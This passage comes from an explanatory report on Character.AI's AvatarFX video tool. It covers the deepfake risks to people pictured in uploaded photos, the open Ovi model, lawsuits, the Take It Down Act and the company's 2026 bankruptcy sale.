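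Teenagers could still use AvatarFX and the feed, according to TechRadar's *Character.ai launches Stories to keep teens engaged*. They also got Stories, a new feature in which they choose between set options to advance an illustrated plot.

Karandeep Anand, then the chief executive, explained the reasoning in a TechCrunch interview that appears in BusinessGhana's *Character AI is ending its chatbot experience for kids*. He objected to chatbots acting as a teenager's conversational partner or friend, and wanted to move teenagers from chatting to creating. BBC News' *Character.ai to ban teens from talking to its AI chatbots* quoted him saying that new gameplay and storytelling features would be "far safer" than an open-ended bot. That remark was not specifically about video, but he told TechCrunch that the company was "doubling down" on AI short videos, along with games and storytelling.

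The change makes sense as a response to the harms described in the lawsuits. The parents described months of private conversation, and Silberling (2025), in *Character.AI will offer interactive 'Stories' to kids instead of open-ended chat*, mentioned concerns about bots that are available around the clock and can start conversations. An AvatarFX clip has a fixed script and doesn't reply. Nomisha Kurian, who has researched AI safety, told BBC News that the change helped separate creative play from more personal exchanges.

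But the argument covers only harm to the app's users, while a deepfake harms the person in the picture, who may never have opened the app. A 15-year-old who can no longer chat can still try to animate a classmate's photo, and the company hoped teenagers would make more videos. So the chat ban did nothing to reduce the deepfake risk, and may have increased it slightly if some teenagers switched from chatting to making videos.

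AvatarFX's safety depends heavily on its block on photos of minors. If the block works, teenagers can't animate their classmates or themselves, and the product would be fairly safe because they could animate mostly cartoons, pets and fictional characters. If it often mistakes 16-year-olds for adults, a classmate's main remaining protection is that AvatarFX alters faces.

The new age checks don't solve this problem, because they estimate the age of the account holder, not of the person in an uploaded photo. A false birth date also still worked, according to ParentsTogether's *Character AI just became the first major AI chatbot platform*, because the company checked existing children's accounts but not new adult ones.

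### Ovi, a video model that anyone can download

In autumn 2025, Character.AI's researchers released Ovi, a video model for people to run on their own computers. Chetwin Low and Weimin Wang, who had built TalkingMachines, developed it with Calder Katyal of Yale University. They published its code and weights (the trained parameters). *Ovi* (Low, Wang and Katyal, 2025) describes a system that generates picture and sound together, whereas AvatarFX fits a video to finished audio. The user writes one prompt that describes the scene and includes the words a character should speak.

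The model has 11 billion parameters, most of them in two networks with the same structure, one for video and one for audio. The video network began as Wan 2.2, an existing open model. The audio network was trained from scratch on hundreds of thousands of hours of sound, mostly speech. The two networks exchange information in each of their 30 layers, so sound and mouth movements can influence each other.

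The audio and video networks also need a shared time scale. A five-second clip consists of 31 compressed video frames but 157 pieces of audio, so piece 100 of the audio belongs with roughly frame 20 of the video. Low and colleagues therefore scale the audio network's position signals by 31/157, or about 0.197. Without this correction, the model has trouble matching sounds to movements.

In a blind comparison, 50 participants clearly preferred Ovi to two earlier models, JavisDiT and UniVerse-1, for sound, picture and synchronisation. Ovi's picture quality was slightly worse than Wan 2.2's, which the Ovi paper attributes to the narrower range of videos used for joint training.

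Ovi accepts an image as well as text, so it can start from a photograph. The first version made five-second clips at 720 by 720 pixels. On 10 November 2025, Low and colleagues released version 1.1, which makes ten-second clips at 960 by 960. The model needs a graphics card with 32 gigabytes of memory, or 24 with a slight loss of quality. With 32 gigabytes, a five-second clip takes about two minutes to generate.

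The image-generator method that the Oxford Internet Institute described needs similar hardware, but Ovi can start from one picture, with no extra training. Ovi is less helpful for copying a voice, because its published settings have no input for a recording. Users can describe a speaker's age, accent or pitch, but would need another tool to imitate a voice the audience knows.

None of AvatarFX's six safeguards appears in the paper or the instructions included with the download. The paper discusses limits on clip length, speed and sound quality, but not misuse. Even if the code contains an undocumented safeguard, a person running it on their own machine could probably remove it. The one-strike rule doesn't deter them either, because they don't need a Character.AI account that could be suspended.

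How much this added to the danger is debatable. Wan 2.2 could already animate a picture, and a capable user could add speech with other software, so Ovi mainly made the process simpler. It still requires an expensive graphics card and some familiarity with the command line, which would rule out most casual teenage users. But Character.AI had promised in April to alter human faces before animating them, and by the end of the year anyone with the right equipment could use its researchers' model without that step.

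### Reported misuse and current availability

TechCrunch's test is the only documented case to have surfaced of someone using AvatarFX to impersonate a real person. The other reported impersonations on Character.AI were chatbots. BBC News described one based on the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein, which had more than 3,000 chats, and Nolan reported that users had made bots of Sewell Setzer after his death.

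The absence of reports is mildly reassuring. Journalists and campaigners were watching the company closely and repeatedly found impersonations in chat, so they would probably have noticed a large number of AvatarFX deepfakes on the public feed. The lack of reports is much weaker evidence against private misuse. A humiliating clip could circulate among 30 pupils without reaching a newspaper, and if someone had cropped out the watermark, nobody might know which tool had made it. There are also no public figures for how many videos people made with AvatarFX, so it is impossible to tell whether the safeguards worked well or few people tried to get around them.

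It is also a little uncertain whether people can still use AvatarFX, but they probably can, since no report of a withdrawal has appeared. The last clear confirmation that it was on offer is TechRadar's report from December 2025. Yildirim (2026) reports in *Character.AI's Latest Bet Is Microdramas That Talk Back* that the company launched short drama series made by an in-house studio in July 2026, and said it eventually wanted to give users tools to make their own. That suggests a shift in its video plans, but doesn't mean that it had withdrawn AvatarFX. When Character.AI filed for bankruptcy in October, it told users that they could "continue to access all services".

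### The court cases and the Take It Down Act

On 21 May 2025, Judge Anne Conway allowed most of Megan Garcia's Florida lawsuit to proceed. She declined to hold, at that early stage, that a chatbot's output is speech protected by the First Amendment. She let the product liability claims proceed where they concerned the app's design rather than the ideas its characters expressed. She also allowed claims against Google to continue, but dismissed the claim for intentional infliction of emotional distress.

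In January 2026, Character.AI and Google agreed to settle with Garcia and with families in Texas, Colorado and New York on undisclosed terms, so no jury will decide whether Character.AI caused Sewell Setzer's death. Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data*, wrote that the plaintiffs in the settled cases had accused the platform of pushing teenagers to self-harm and suicide.

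No known claim in these cases concerned video. The Florida complaint and the first Texas complaint predate AvatarFX, and the later families also sued over chatbots. So no court has considered whether the AvatarFX safeguards were adequate.

The Florida ruling would probably be of limited use to someone impersonated in a clip. Product liability mainly deals with physical harm, whereas a fake confession damages a person's reputation. In AvatarFX, unlike in chat, the user can also type the whole script, which would give the company a stronger argument for protection under Section 230. The victim could answer that the company's model created the video.

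Congress had meanwhile passed the Take It Down Act, which took effect on 19 May 2025 and makes it a crime to knowingly publish intimate images of an identifiable person without their consent. It covers real images and "digital forgeries", meaning fakes made with AI or other software that a reasonable viewer could not tell from real images. Threatening to publish such images can also be a crime. Platforms that host users' posts had until 19 May 2026 to set up a system for removing such images within 48 hours of a valid request from the victim, and the FTC enforces that duty.

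In the act, "intimate" essentially means nudity or sexually explicit conduct. The act could apply to someone who used AvatarFX to make a sexual fake of a classmate and posted it, and the feed would probably have to remove the video on request. The act does not cover a fake clip of a fully dressed teacher confessing to theft, however realistic or damaging. The teacher might be able to sue for defamation or under a state law on the use of a person's likeness, but could not use the act to have the clip removed within 48 hours.

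### The bankruptcy and the sale

Character Technologies filed for Chapter 11 bankruptcy in Delaware on 12 October 2026. Chapter 11 lets a company keep operating under court supervision while it reorganises or sells its business. In *An Update on Character.ai* (2026), the company blamed "significant legal, regulatory, and operational headwinds" and warned that it would wind down the platform if it found no suitable buyer.

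Disney made the first offer, $20 million for a permanent, non-exclusive licence to some of the company's technology, which left the app itself without a buyer. On 14 November, Character.AI chose Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC as the opening bidder for the rest, at $10 million in cash. *Character.AI will auction chats from 2.1 million minors' accounts Tuesday* (Hong, 2026) reported that the bidder had existed for one day. Character.AI tried to keep the bidder's backer secret, but the judge made disclosure a condition of approving the bid, and Harrison Dupré identified the backer as Octave Advisors, a New York investment firm.

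The attorneys general of 41 states and the District of Columbia opposed the plan. They said the sale would hand over private chats from more than 21 million American accounts, 2.1 million of them belonging to minors, without meaningful limits on how the buyer could use the data. They also argued that the platform could not be sold without the safeguards that state consumer protection and companion-chatbot laws require. Jones (2026), in *Character.AI's December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids' Data*, urged the court to pause the sale of the AI models as well, until the court knew whether the company had built them with data it had no right to use.

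The company announced the auction result on 2 December. Smirks and Pangs won the brand, the website, the apps and the AI models with a bid of "over $32 million in cash and other valuable consideration", according to *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026). The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026) reported only the cash portion, $24.7 million. Disney won its licence for $20 million. Immersive Holdings LLC will be entitled to buy the platform if the main deal fails.

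The announced terms exclude under-18 users' accounts and associated data from the transfer to Smirks and Pangs. This meets one of the states' main objections, but it depends on Character.AI knowing which users are minors. The account of a teenager who registered as an adult could still be transferred. So could a photo of a child that an adult uploaded to AvatarFX, if Character.AI kept it, because the exclusion is based on the account holder's age.

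As of 6 December, the court had not approved either sale. The hearing was moved from 3 and 4 December to 7 and 8 December, and the company expects to complete both deals around the end of the month.

No published term requires the buyer to keep the video safeguards. In *Character.ai's $10m sale hinges on moving chats without further consent*, Rijo (2026) examined the contract that Smirks and Pangs signed on 16 November. Under it, Character.AI's promises about consent, age checks and minors expire when the sale closes, and the buyer commits to no privacy or safety rules after that. The contract also calls for a court order that imposes no obligations the buyer hasn't accepted. In *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions*, Rijo (2026) found that an earlier template left out all nine conditions that 39 states and the District of Columbia had set for a buyer.

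The final terms may be stricter, since the price rose at the auction and the announcement excludes minors' accounts. The company also says that Smirks and Pangs is "committed to maintaining the high safety and privacy standards" of the platform. But this general statement in a press release doesn't mention video, altered faces or watermarks.

The judge could still attach conditions, and state laws will apply to the new owner. For example, if Smirks and Pangs advertised that it alters faces but quietly turned the feature off, a state could accuse it of deceiving consumers. States would find it harder to object if the company openly dropped the feature, because their filing relies on consumer protection and companion-chatbot laws, neither of which clearly requires a company to disguise people in uploaded photos.
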